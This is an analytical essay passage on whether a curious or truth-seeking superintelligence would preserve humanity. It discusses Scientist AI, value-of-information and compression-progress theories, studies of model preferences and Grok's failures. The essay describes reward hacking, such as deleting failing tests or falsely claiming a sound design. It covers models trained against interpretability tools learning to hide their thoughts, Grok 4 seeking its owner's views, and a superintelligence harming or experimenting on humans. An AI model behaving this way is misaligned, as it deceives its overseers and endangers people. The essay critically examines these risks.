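Mowshowitz, like Patel with his million varieties of robot, suggests that an AI could create variety itself. One objection is that a designer might not know which differences matter, and could pass on its blind spots to everything it designs. This is a problem, especially if all the new minds learn from the same data. But Thompson's random groups did well even though nobody had picked their members for useful differences. A superintelligence could vary its designs at random too, and keep the ones that found something new.

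Humans also differ less than we tend to think. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different to us but had brains nearly identical in structure. In the space of all possible minds, they would be close together. Eight billion people would give an AI a large sample from one small region of that space. It might still find the sample useful, because human minds come from a long evolutionary history that it didn't design. That would make us helpful to it, at least for a time, but far from indispensable.

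### Understanding without wanting anything

Musk imagines that whatever understands the universe will be an agent that wants to understand it, and therefore wants to survive and grow. Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, which would understand the universe without having these desires.

It has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The system doesn't settle on one favourite theory. It weighs them all according to how well they fit the data and how short they are:

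weight of a theory ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length in bits)

If two theories fit the data equally well and one is ten bits shorter, the shorter one gets 1,024 times the weight. To answer a question, the system takes the weighted average of all the theories' predictions. There are far too many theories to list, so a neural network would have to approximate the answer.

Bengio and colleagues think a dangerous agent has intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have plenty of intelligence, very little ability to act, and no goals. It would give the probability that a drug is toxic the way a thermometer gives a temperature, with no preference for one result over another.

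The system could still help with experiments by suggesting those likely to tell competing theories apart. People would carry them out and add the results to the data. Zitnik describes a similar division of labour for biomedicine, in which scientists choose the experiments and the AI tracks what each result means for each hypothesis.

If this works, the link between understanding and expansion is much weaker than Musk supposes. More computing power would make Scientist AI more accurate, and more data would let it discover things it had missed, but it wouldn't try to get either. Musk is right that a mind has to exist to understand the universe, but it doesn't have to want to exist. Scientist AI would have no reason to object if its owners switched it off.

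It might fail in several ways. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI that tried to maximise the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do so by making the world more predictable. People are hard to predict, so this could be very bad for us. Even an honest prediction can change what happens. A forecast of a bank run, for example, could cause one. Someone could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and following its answers.

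To avoid the first problem, they want to train the system on a fixed set of data, without rewarding it for the effects of its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Bengio, formalizes this idea as consequence-invariance. Roughly, the training objective J should give a predictor Q the same score if one shuffles the future consequences of its answers and keeps everything else the same, so that J(Q) = J(σQ) for any such shuffle σ. Training an AI this way does not directly encourage it to steer events.

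Bengio's nonprofit LawZero says in its announcement of *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that, under clearly stated conditions, the chance of accidentally training a dangerous system is extremely small. Separate code that people can inspect would handle any searching or tool use the wider system needs. These arguments concern a design, and a full-scale version might not meet the conditions. When Bengio and colleagues made their proposal, researchers had tried the methods for generating theories only in narrow domains, with theories short enough for fairly small networks.

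An agent might also learn faster. It could run its own laboratory all night and build new instruments when it needed them, while Scientist AI would have to wait for people to do this work. So the proposal is a stronger argument against the claim that understanding *requires* an expanding agent than against the claim that such an agent would be good at it.

Scientist AI would rely on people for its experiments, but only because its designers set it up that way. It would have no goals, so it wouldn't need people to achieve them. It would also have no motive to harm humanity, but it would do nothing to protect us.

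### Whose intelligence would have to grow?

Even if Musk is right that some truths about the universe will stay hidden without much greater intelligence, that intelligence could be human or artificial. An AI could improve itself, build other AIs, or help humans become more intelligent.

Helping humans would usually be slower than copying AIs. It takes about twenty-five years to raise and educate a physicist, and the next one has to start from the beginning. Copying a trained AI takes very little time, and the copy knows everything the original knew. An AI would have little reason to spend the extra time on human explainers if Deutsch is right that all explainers can understand the same things. If McGinn is right, it would want minds that can form new concepts, and designing them from scratch might work better than modifying ours.

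An AI could conclude that the universe needs far more intelligence and never consider educating people. People might be worth enhancing if that took few resources, or if they could grasp something that no machine could. Otherwise, the need for more intelligence could even be bad for us, since computers use land and electricity that people also want.

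## Would a superintelligence be curious, by default or by training?

Musk's argument depends on the AI being curious. A superintelligence might become curious on its own because curiosity is useful, or its developers might train it to be.

Curiosity is useful. An AI trying to cure malaria has to learn about mosquitoes, and it can't always tell in advance which facts about them will matter. A raccoon that fiddles with every sealed container in the trash wastes a lot of time, but it will probably eat better than one that only opens containers it already knows. That is presumably why animals evolved curiosity, and one might expect any mind that has to learn about a complicated world to develop it too.

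In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares argues that this argument confuses different meanings of "curiosity". The word can mean a pleasure we value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave us, or a way of behaving, such as noticing a surprise and investigating it until it makes sense. An AI would need the behaviour to achieve anything difficult, but it wouldn't necessarily have the drive or the pleasure. He compares this with survival. A robot sent to fetch coffee can avoid walking in front of trucks without fearing death, because it has worked out that it can't deliver the coffee if it is crushed.

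An AI that only behaves curiously would stop studying people once it expected to gain nothing more from learning about them. Musk's argument requires an AI that would still want to know about people after that point.

### What a fact is worth

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another online page for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could do the work of curiosity by estimating the value of information. As a formula, this is:

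value of information = expected payoff if it learns first − expected payoff if it chooses now

Suppose a farmer can plant wheat, which will earn her 50, or saffron, which will earn her 100 if her soil suits it and nothing if it doesn't. She thinks there is a 0.4 chance that it does. Saffron's expected payoff is 0.4 × 100 = 40, so if she has to choose now, she plants wheat and gets 50.

Now suppose someone offers her a soil test that is always right. There is a 0.4 chance that it will show she should plant saffron, which will then earn 100, and a 0.6 chance that she will plant wheat instead and earn 50. Before she sees the result, she expects to earn 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70. The test is worth 70 − 50 = 20 to her, and she shouldn't pay more than that for it.

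A test that is right 80% of the time, whatever the soil is like, is worth 10, but one that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing. A favourable result from the weaker test would raise the chance that her soil suits saffron from 40% to 50%, but saffron's expected payoff would then be 50, no better than wheat's. She would know more about her soil but have no reason to change what she plants. If the price of wheat doubled, even the perfect test would be worthless, because saffron could never beat wheat.

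So an agent that values information only as a means will stop inquiring when no answer it could get would change its choice, which may be long before it understands the subject. For example, the farmer who turns down the 60% test still doesn't know whether saffron would grow in her field.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind could plan for discoveries it hasn't imagined by looking at many past surprises, learning which kinds of things tend to be worth investigating, and setting aside some effort for them. This is their reply to the objection that nobody can put a number on such a discovery, as when someone digs up an odd patch of dirt for no particular reason and finds buried treasure. The mind might always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, but dig up discoloured ground only when digging takes little effort. Human curiosity also comes from what was useful to our ancestors,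 and evolution hasn't had time to update it for modern science. That may be why many people enjoy the story of Thor throwing lightning bolts but find the physics of lightning dull.

This is a good answer to the claim that a mind can't learn well without enjoying it, but it is less convincing as a prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely use a calculation of this kind in place of curiosity, but they don't say this is certain.

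### When to stop exploring

People also get bored, which keeps them from doing the same thing forever. An AI without boredom would still have to balance exploration (trying new things to find out how good they are) against exploitation (using the best thing found so far). Someone who has just moved to a city for ten years should try a lot of restaurants, because she will have years to go back to the good ones. On her last night she should probably go to her favourite, because she couldn't return to a better one if she found it.

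Yudkowsky and Soares give the extreme example of a superintelligence that controls a billion galaxies and wants only to eat cheesecake, the tastier the better. It can't calculate the best recipe, so it has to taste the candidates. It might spend a million years and one galaxy tasting every plausible kind of cheesecake, never the same one twice, until it expected almost no further improvement. Then it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that one until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it wouldn't care.

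The cheesecake example is unrealistic, but it shows that an AI could explore more thoroughly than humanity ever has, using only a billionth of its resources, and then stop for good. It could stop because its goal is cheesecake and it values knowledge only as a means to that goal. An AI that wanted knowledge for its own sake would have a reason to continue.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI without that desire would have little reason to acquire it. They compare doing so to taking a drug that makes you feel delighted whenever you open a car door. You already open car doors to get into cars, and the drug wouldn't make you any better at buying groceries. They add that even an AI that started with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. That seems right if the AI regards its curiosity as a tool. But if discovery is one of its final goals, it would lose something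 it wants by replacing the drive, and by Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments it would have a reason not to.

### How training could produce real curiosity

Human curiosity is an example of a useful habit turning into a final goal. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, and investigating things often helped them do so. But most people who solve crosswords or study distant galaxies now do it for its own sake, not to have more children.

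Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake. They say an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about information, although these very likely wouldn't be exactly like human curiosity.

One commenter on Soares's post goes further and expects powerful AIs to have curiosity drives by default. A superintelligence could work out when exploring would be useful, but a system that is still learning can't plan that well yet. It would benefit from a reward for improving its model of the world, because success at difficult tasks is too rare to learn much from. Some engineers already do this by giving a learning system a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed rewarding compression progress, which a system makes when it finds a regularity that shortens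 its description of the data.

Another commenter argues the opposite. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy a grown cat's skills into its brain, but a robot cat could start life with those skills installed. A fleet of robot cats could also pool their experiences, and they might explore best if each committed stubbornly to one theory of the world until it succeeded or failed. The fleet would learn a great deal even though none of its members was curious.

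Both commenters could be right, but about different systems. Whether a superintelligence is curious would then depend on how developers trained it.

Language models first learn by predicting human writing, and they might pick up curiosity from it, since much of it is by people who were fascinated by their subjects. If a model acquired those people's interests, that would support Musk's argument more than general curiosity would, because humans are very interested in other humans. An AI without those interests could be curious about prime numbers and not about us. But a model might also imitate curiosity without having it, as an actor can play an enthusiastic botanist without caring about plants. Soares warns that an AI could be good at predicting how people talk about their emotions without having any that affect what it does.

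### What current models do

Researchers can't look up a model's final goals, but they can observe what it chooses. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) tested 20 models from ten developers and made each one carry out the task it chose. In one experiment, models chose between doing a task and doing twice as much of it. They were more likely to choose the shorter version when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models.

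The researchers also gave the models free time. When the models could only write, they produced very similar essays, most often about memory and attention, and another model labelled 336 of the 400 results "contemplative". But when they had a web browser and a command line, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw fractals and run Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation that produces complicated patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

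Reading astronomy news unprompted looks like curiosity, but each session lasted at most ten steps, and Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean only a stable tendency to choose one thing over another. Among questions from real people, the models preferred those that asked them to explain a concept, which is a preference for explaining rather than learning. The researchers couldn't test the models before developers turned them into assistants, so they don't know where the preferences came from. They argue that developers probably didn't intend many of them, since a company that sells help with tedious work has no reason to train its model to avoid such work.

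Preferences also seem to become more orderly as models improve. Mazeika and colleagues found in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that larger models were less likely to prefer outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A. They asked models what they preferred, though, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) cautions that stated preferences often diverge from behaviour. But Wang and colleagues saw the same trend when models chose between questions.

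Even a stable preference may belong to a character that the model is playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a pattern of activity inside two models that predicts which tasks they will choose. Strengthening or weakening the pattern changed the models' choices. But the pattern could flip sign when a model took on an evil persona. If a model's love of discovery worked like this, a change of role alone might remove it.

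A more direct test of curiosity gave discouraging results. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where AI agents would come across them, for instance in a file named "solution" in the agent's working folder. On command-line tasks, the agents found the solution in about 80% of runs but did anything with it in only 37% to 50%. The gap was wider on everyday digital tasks such as managing email. In over 97% of runs on those tasks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b read that a certain command would return the full solution, but it used the command in about 0.5%.

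The agents might have avoided the solution because they suspected a trap or thought using it would be cheating. The researchers had another model read the agents' reasoning, and it found no case of an agent avoiding the solution out of suspicion. In most cases, the agents didn't mention the solution in their reasoning. When the researchers put the solution directly into the agents' instructions, the agents used it much more often.

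The models tested were not the most capable available, and thinking for longer helped. On the command-line tasks, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs with little reasoning and 37% with a lot. So stronger models may do much better. But competence and curiosity didn't always increase together. Giving agents a special tool for editing files made them better at fixing software but less likely to look at a solution they had found. The researchers also tried three ways of training agents to use what they found, and none worked.

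### Training a machine to seek the truth

If curiosity doesn't reliably appear by itself, a developer could try to train it in. But developers can only reward a model for something they can measure, such as agreement with an answer key or approval from human graders, rather than for seeking the truth itself. Training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose graders mark a model's answers to 100 questions and are wrong about five of them. A model that always tells the truth will score 95, while one that always says what the graders believe will score 100, so training will favour the second. That model has learned a proxy, a goal that usually leads to the same behaviour as the intended one but sometimes doesn't. Perfect graders wouldn't entirely solve this, because both models would then score 100 and we couldn't tell from the scores which goal a model had learned.

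Musk's idea of truth-seeking is fairly demanding. He told Patel in the Cheeky Pint interview that Grok's axioms should be as close to true as possible and not contradict each other, and that its conclusions should follow from them with the right probability. He also wants it to be "correct, not politically correct". This describes a careful thinker well, but it doesn't specify what an engineer should reward.

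Patel raised the problem of reward hacking, in which a system gets its reward without doing what its developers wanted. A model meant to fix a program might delete the test that the program keeps failing. He said people can catch this now, but a future AI might design a SpaceX engine that nobody can check, and be rewarded for falsely claiming to have designed it properly.

Musk replied that "reality is the best verifier." He argued that physics is the one test that can't be gamed, since an engine either works or doesn't. He expects future training to consist largely of testing a system's designs and theories against the physical world.

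That would remove one kind of proxy. If the reward depends on whether the rocket flies, a model can't earn it by flattering a grader who is wrong about rockets. But Patel pointed out that an AI could be right about physics and still lie to people, since it can "fool our ability to tell what it did with reality". For example, it could design an engine that passes every test but contains a hidden flaw. Musk answered that humans fool each other all the time, which is true but does little to address Patel's objection.

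Many truths also have no quick test. A rocket launch can't show why the Roman Republic fell or whether a new school policy will make children happier in thirty years. And a model rewarded for working engines might end up wanting working engines rather than truth. Musk is right that it would need accurate beliefs about physics, but it might value them only as a means to something else, as the farmer values hers about soil.

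He also suggested building "debuggers" that trace a model's mistakes or attempts at deception back to their origin, down to single neurons if necessary. This is more promising because it would examine the model's reasoning and not only its results. Mowshowitz suspects that Musk wants to train the model against the tools that read its thoughts, which Mowshowitz calls "The Most Forbidden Technique". A model trained this way could learn to hide its thoughts from the tools. The danger is smaller if developers use the tools only to inspect the model.

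Musk's favourite warning illustrates the problem with proxies. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith without telling them about it, so it decides to kill them and deliver their bodies. Musk concludes that we shouldn't make AI lie. Mowshowitz thinks the story is about a machine that does what people asked for instead of what they wanted. HAL already understood its situation, so more truth-seeking wouldn't have saved the crew.

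### Grok's record

Musk has marketed Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking" chatbot, so its behaviour offers some evidence about how easily a developer can instil that goal.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering questions about baseball and video games with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posts about. According to Newsday (2025), xAI said an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation in February, after someone told Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. The company promised stricter reviews and published Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with a user's message.

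It happened again in July, more seriously. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok in its published instructions to "not shy away from" politically incorrect claims. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update that had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) lists the lines xAI held responsible. One was that Grok would "tell it like it is" and was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Others were instructions to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its replies engaging.

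Whoever wrote the first line may have wanted honesty, but offending the politically correct is a poor proxy for it, because falsehoods can offend them as easily as truths. xAI said the lines together led Grok to reinforce any hatred already in the thread and to ignore its core values in order to be engaging.

xAI also said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). That may be true of the immediate cause. But Musk was unhappy with what models learn from as well. In a post of 13 July, which Maginative (2025) quotes, he complained that the internet contains a mountain of left-wing nonsense, a smaller mountain of right-wing nonsense, and not much in between.

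A less noticed fault that month is better evidence about learned goals. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for the opinions of xAI or Musk. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and, identifying itself as xAI's model, tried to align itself with the company. xAI didn't mention any instruction to do this. If Grok 4 worked this out for itself, it was trying to find out what its owner thought instead of what was true. xAI responded by adding a line telling Grok to rely on independent analysis.

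In 2026, researchers at the design studio Convovo asked models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American election races. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The results suggest that two models can absorb very different leanings while their makers describe both as helpful and accurate. They don't show that either model is dishonest, because whom to vote for isn't a question of fact and the ordinary apps declined to answer when asked directly.

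Grok may be about as reliable as its rivals on plain facts. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to Grok and four other chatbots every day for ten weeks, and found that they usually answered correctly but made some mistakes with complete confidence. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* attributes specific mistakes only to Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. But Grok 4.1 was among the 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested, and all 20 avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things being equal, a model would choose such a question only about one time in seven. A truth-seeker shouldn't mind these questions, even though avoiding them isn't lying.

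The most serious accusations against Grok in 2026 concern sexual content rather than truth. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and affiliated companies, alleging that Grok had generated child sexual abuse material and sexualised images of people without their consent (Puri, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States*). The company says that such content is unacceptable and that it has strengthened its safeguards (*Два штата США подали в суд на SpaceX из-за сексуализированных дипфейков*, 2026, in Russian). No court has decided the case yet. A system could be perfectly accurate about the universe and still need safeguards of this kind. Mowshowitz reports that xAI's former safety team has left, and that Musk responded that safety is everyone's job there.

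This evidence doesn't rule out a curious or honest superintelligence. Grok is a chatbot, and several of its worst failures came from a few lines of instructions rather than from goals it learned in training. A more careful company might have avoided them, and a much more capable system might not take its goals from a prompt.

Grok's record is better evidence about developers. xAI had strong reasons to want a truth-seeking Grok, but more than once its instructions produced something else. xAI found out because users saw the results, and in July 2025 it was able to stop Grok's replies the same evening and rewrite the instructions. Musk doesn't expect anyone to have that kind of control over a superintelligence, so xAI would have to get the goal right before it built one.

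## Would a curious superintelligence choose to study humans, and for how long?

Suppose somebody builds a superintelligence that wants to understand things for their own sake. It could study people, but also beetles, prime numbers or the insides of stars. Its choice would depend on what makes a subject interesting to it. Schmidhuber has a theory of interestingness that is precise enough to calculate with.

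### Interest as compression

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) treats explaining something as describing it more briefly. A full record of how a thousand apples fell would fill many pages. Someone who knows Newton's law of gravity can replace most of those pages with a short formula and a note of where each apple started.

He distinguishes beauty from interest. Something is beautiful to an observer that can describe it in few bits, but interesting only while the observer is still learning to shorten the description. A song may still be beautiful when you play it for the tenth time in a row, but by then you have stopped discovering anything in it.

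For a learning machine, he turns this into a reward:

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

Here h(≤t+1) is everything the machine has observed so far, p(t) is the compression program it had a moment ago, and p(t+1) is the program it has now. C is the number of bits each program needs to describe the whole history. The reward is the number of bits the machine saves by improving its program. Both programs have to describe the same history, because otherwise a machine that had just seen a lot of new data would seem to have got worse.

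Suppose a machine has a million bits of observations of a village, and the program it starts with can describe them in 600,000 bits. It notices that most people's days follow the school timetable, which shortens the description to 400,000 bits and gives it a reward of 200,000. Later it works out which families aren't on speaking terms, which shortens the description to 390,000 bits and gives it a reward of 10,000. If it then finds no more patterns, it gets no further reward, however much it knows about the village.

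These rewards add up to 210,000, which is the first description's length minus the last one's. The machine can never earn more from this record than the 600,000 bits it started with. So a fixed record of humanity would eventually stop being interesting, although the machine couldn't be sure when, because no general method can find the shortest description of a piece of data. To keep earning rewards, it would need new observations with new patterns in them. This helps Musk's argument, because living people, unlike an archive, produce new observations.

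The new observations have to contain patterns. A machine in a dark room gets no reward because it can already describe what it sees in a few bits. It also gets no reward from a screen of random static, because static has no pattern to find.

Musk argues in the Cheeky Pint interview that an AI would lose information by eliminating humanity. In the usual technical sense, an hour of static contains more information than an hour of film, because nobody can predict the next dot. Yet a curious AI could erase the static without losing anything it might have learned. Musk's argument therefore needs the narrower claim that humanity contains patterns the AI hasn't found yet. That is surely true at first, but fewer such patterns remain as the AI learns.

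### The noisy television

Schmidhuber's first curious machines, in 1990, instead earned a reward whenever they failed to predict what happened next, on the assumption that they would learn from the mistake. By 1991 he had pointed out that such a machine can collect rewards forever from something it will never learn to predict. Researchers now call this the noisy-TV problem.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, showed how well this simple kind of curiosity can work and how it fails. They trained agents in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games, and rewarded them only for failing to predict the consequences of their own actions. The agents got no reward for scoring points, but one version still outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. The agents learned to avoid dying because it sent them back to the start, which they had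 already seen. When the researchers made both players in Pong curious, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

The researchers also built a maze of nine rooms and gave agents a reward for reaching the last one. Agents without curiosity never reached it, while curious ones usually learned to get there every time. Then they added a television that showed something unpredictable whenever the agent changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, though agents sometimes learned to reach the last room reliably if they trained for long enough.

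One attempted fix was to make agents curious only about things they could affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this failed when the agent had a remote control, because it could then affect the television.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, also rewarded improvement. Their agent has one network that predicts what will happen and a second that estimates how wrong the first would have been before its latest update. The agent's reward is that estimate minus the first network's current error. In a test of how fully it explored the possible movements of a small car, noise reduced its exploration by 12%, compared with 33% to 86% for six other methods. Without noise, four of those methods explored more than it did.

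Hou and colleagues describe robust exploration as an open problem, and measuring improvement is also difficult. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out that a model's errors can stay level, or even temporarily grow, while it is still learning. An agent that looked only at its errors would wrongly conclude that it had stopped learning or started to forget.

These experiments used small agents in simple worlds. A superintelligence would presumably notice that it was watching static, but it would have no reason to stop if it wanted unpredictability. The two kinds of curiosity also create a dilemma for Musk. An AI that sought prediction errors would always find more in humans, since nobody can predict people perfectly, but it could get more errors from static with much less effort. An AI that sought improvement would ignore the static, but it would also lose interest in humans once it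 stopped getting better at understanding them.

The blogger Scott Alexander raised a broader version of this problem in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on Astral Codex Ten. He suspected that most formal definitions of curiosity would give something people find very boring a higher score than anything they find interesting. He also imagined an AI whose developers reward it whenever it acts curious. It uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune, so it seems to have learned the right goal. But its actual goal may be complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to achieve if the solar system were empty. Or it may be curious only about things that already exist, in which case it might forbid people to have children because children would make the world more complicated.

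### How long the interest would last

Schmidhuber expects curious AIs to be interested in us for a time. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, he predicted that some would stay fascinated with life, "at least as long as they don't fully understand it". Most would be more interested in the opportunities for robots and software in space. He expected them to spread through the galaxy without humans playing a significant part, and he thought this was fine.

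He said much the same that December in The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). He said AIs would be extremely interested in us, and in their own origins, until they understood life and civilisation. In the long run, he said, they would be much more interested in one another, as frogs are in other frogs.

His theory suggests that the interest could end even sooner, because a curious machine would also leave a subject if it could make faster progress elsewhere for the same effort. Suppose another year in the village would save it 10,000 bits, while a year studying a newly discovered ocean under the ice of a moon would save it 50,000. If it could study only one, it should choose the ocean and leave the village partly understood. A superintelligence with many computers could study both, but it would still move computers away from the village whenever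 it could learn more by using them elsewhere.

Schmidhuber expects the AIs to emigrate when they lose interest. He reassured The Hindu's interviewer that people are much smarter than frogs and there are still plenty of frogs. But he conceded that humans have accidentally exterminated many species. About two in five amphibian species are now threatened with extinction, largely because people have drained or cleared their habitats.

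An AI would also have to judge whether humans were likely to teach it anything more. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask how far past discoveries about something predict future ones. They find that the main clue is how recently the last breakthrough came. Leaving out a smaller correction, the chance of another one is roughly:

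chance of another breakthrough ≈ 2^−(t − m)

Here m is the complexity, in bits, of the explanation that produced the last breakthrough, and t is the complexity of the explanations the machine has searched so far. If it searches explanations ten bits more complex without success, the chance falls by a factor of about a thousand. The number and size of the earlier breakthroughs hardly affect this chance.

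The formula holds under two standard assumptions about the kinds of data a machine is likely to meet. Under another assumption, which favours data that fast programs can produce, the machine should expect almost no further progress. All these results describe ideal searches that would take longer than is physically possible, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems, including about 2.3 billion programs in one of them. They found a similar pattern. The longer it had been since the last improvement, the less improvement was still to come.

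An AI that followed this rule would keep studying humans as long as it made discoveries about them, and would probably stop after a long period without any. Stopping might be a mistake, since scholars made little progress on the ancient script Linear B for decades before Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952. But the AI would be acting reasonably on the evidence it had, and humans might not be able to persuade it to continue.

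### More interesting than what?

A curious AI would rather study people than the rocks of Mars if those were its only options. But as Patel hinted to Musk, it could also turn either into something else.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, an online page for their book. They say a superintelligence might build other minds to study or talk to, but that for almost any values it might have, the most fascinating minds it could build would not be human.

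*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* illustrates this with symmetry, because it sounds less noble than truth or beauty. Human bodies are symmetrical, and people make huge numbers of symmetrical car wheels, but an AI that loved symmetry wouldn't need to keep us for either reason. It could rearrange our atoms into something more symmetrical, or build factories that made wheels faster than we do.

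Musk replied to Patel that identical robots would be a poor substitute for humanity, and Schmidhuber's theory supports him. Once a machine can describe one robot, it needs few extra bits to describe a million copies, so it would learn almost nothing from the copies. But it might learn more from Patel's million varieties of robot than from us.

A better reply is that the AI may not have to choose between studying humans and studying something more interesting. Jupiter has more than 300 times the mass of Earth, so if the AI wanted to see a civilisation of intelligent lizards, it could build one from Jupiter's material and leave us where we are. To be worth keeping, humanity would then only have to be more interesting than the least interesting project the AI would otherwise put on Earth. Even if the first civilisation it designed taught it more than we could, the ten-thousandth might teach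 it less.

This makes the curiosity argument stronger than Yudkowsky and Soares allow, but it depends on the AI running out of more interesting things to study before it has used up the other planets. An AI that can keep inventing new kinds of mind may never run out. It would also want scientific instruments, which can use any amount of material, and Alexander joked that it would take Earth apart to build a really big particle accelerator.

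A superintelligence might also be interested in different things about humans than we are. Herrmann and Schmidhuber warn that what helps a human learn won't necessarily help a machine with a different design and different knowledge. In one of Alexander's examples, the most complex thing about people turns out to be how their fingerprints form, while their food culture follows from a few taste receptors and is very dull. The AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed people nothing but nutrient sludge.

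### Would history have to run its course?

The best defence of the curiosity argument is that humanity keeps changing. People invented printing, jazz and the stock market, and each gave later generations something new to react to. A scholar who understood everything about Europe in 1400 would still have had most of its history left to learn. If humanity keeps changing like this, an AI could study us for a very long time and still make discoveries.

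Herrmann and Schmidhuber give this idea some support. They suggest that living things and the weather may provide an almost endless supply of patterns, because each discovery exposes new puzzles. For such subjects, they expect a long history of discoveries to predict further discoveries better than their formula implies. They don't mention human history, but it seems to be a similar subject. However, they present this as an intuition that still needs a proper theory. They also say the same about the Mandelbrot set and Conway's Game of Life, which an AI could study without any people.

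Human history may also be computationally irreducible, in Wolfram's sense, in which case the AI could find out how it unfolds only by letting every step happen and watching.

But a simulation also goes through every step, and it could do so faster than events on Earth. In his 2017 essay, Schmidhuber estimated that ten billion human brains together perform at most 10^30 meaningful operations per second. A one-kilogram computer at the limits of physics could perform more than 10^20 times as many. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, and imitating a brain might take many more operations than the brain itself performs. Still, a factor of 10^20 leaves a large margin for a slower computer and an inefficient imitation.

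A simulation would be less useful for predicting what the people now alive will do. Small errors at the start would grow, as they do in weather forecasts, and the simulated people would soon marry different partners and fight different wars. An AI that wanted to know *our* future would therefore have to keep us, but it could learn more about how civilisations develop in general from a thousand simulated histories than from one real one. For example, it could rerun the summer of 1914 without the assassination in Sarajevo and see how often a world war broke out anyway. Understanding the universe seems to depend more on this general knowledge than on knowing what happens next on one planet.

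Alexander predicted that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan all humans, destroy the originals because they were inconvenient, and use the scans in simulations. Most of these simulations would be crude and take little computing power, like the computer game SimCity, whose citizens are little more than sets of traffic preferences. He didn't know whether people in more detailed simulations would be conscious, and he thought the AI wouldn't care.

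The AI might still want real populations, because a simulation can leave out something important that its designer didn't know about. It might keep them the way the biologist Richard Lenski kept twelve populations of *E. coli*, which he started from the same strain in 1988. After more than 30,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which *E. coli* normally can't do.

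Lenski's experiment supports the idea that an observer has to let history run, since the researchers would have missed the discovery if they had stopped after ten years. It also shows how little freedom the subjects need. The researchers kept the bacteria in flasks and froze samples every 500 generations so they could restart from an earlier point. Every day they moved 1% of each population into a fresh flask, and eventually threw the rest away. They have stayed curious for decades, but their curiosity has done little for individual bacteria.

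Modern humanity is poorly suited to that experiment because its eight billion people trade, travel and watch the same films. They share one history, with no other to compare it with. A curious AI might prefer a hundred isolated populations of ten thousand people each, which would require only a million people, about one in eight thousand of those now alive.

Civilisations that the AI designed itself could replace humans for many purposes, but they would teach it little about what other naturally evolved civilisations might be like. Humans are the only natural example it could reach, which is probably its best reason to study us. But we would become a worse example over time, because a civilisation living under a superintelligence no longer develops as it would have done alone. The AI would have to hide from us, or learn what it could from our past.

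### The life of a research subject

Even if a curious AI kept people alive to study them, it might not treat them well. Alexander argues that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies seldom does the flies any good.

Schmidhuber's formula doesn't measure how the subjects feel. A famine and a festival give the AI the same reward if they teach it equally much. A peaceful town where each year is much like the last would soon give it no reward, and it might learn more by starting a feud there. Alexander suggests that the AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer, as a control group.

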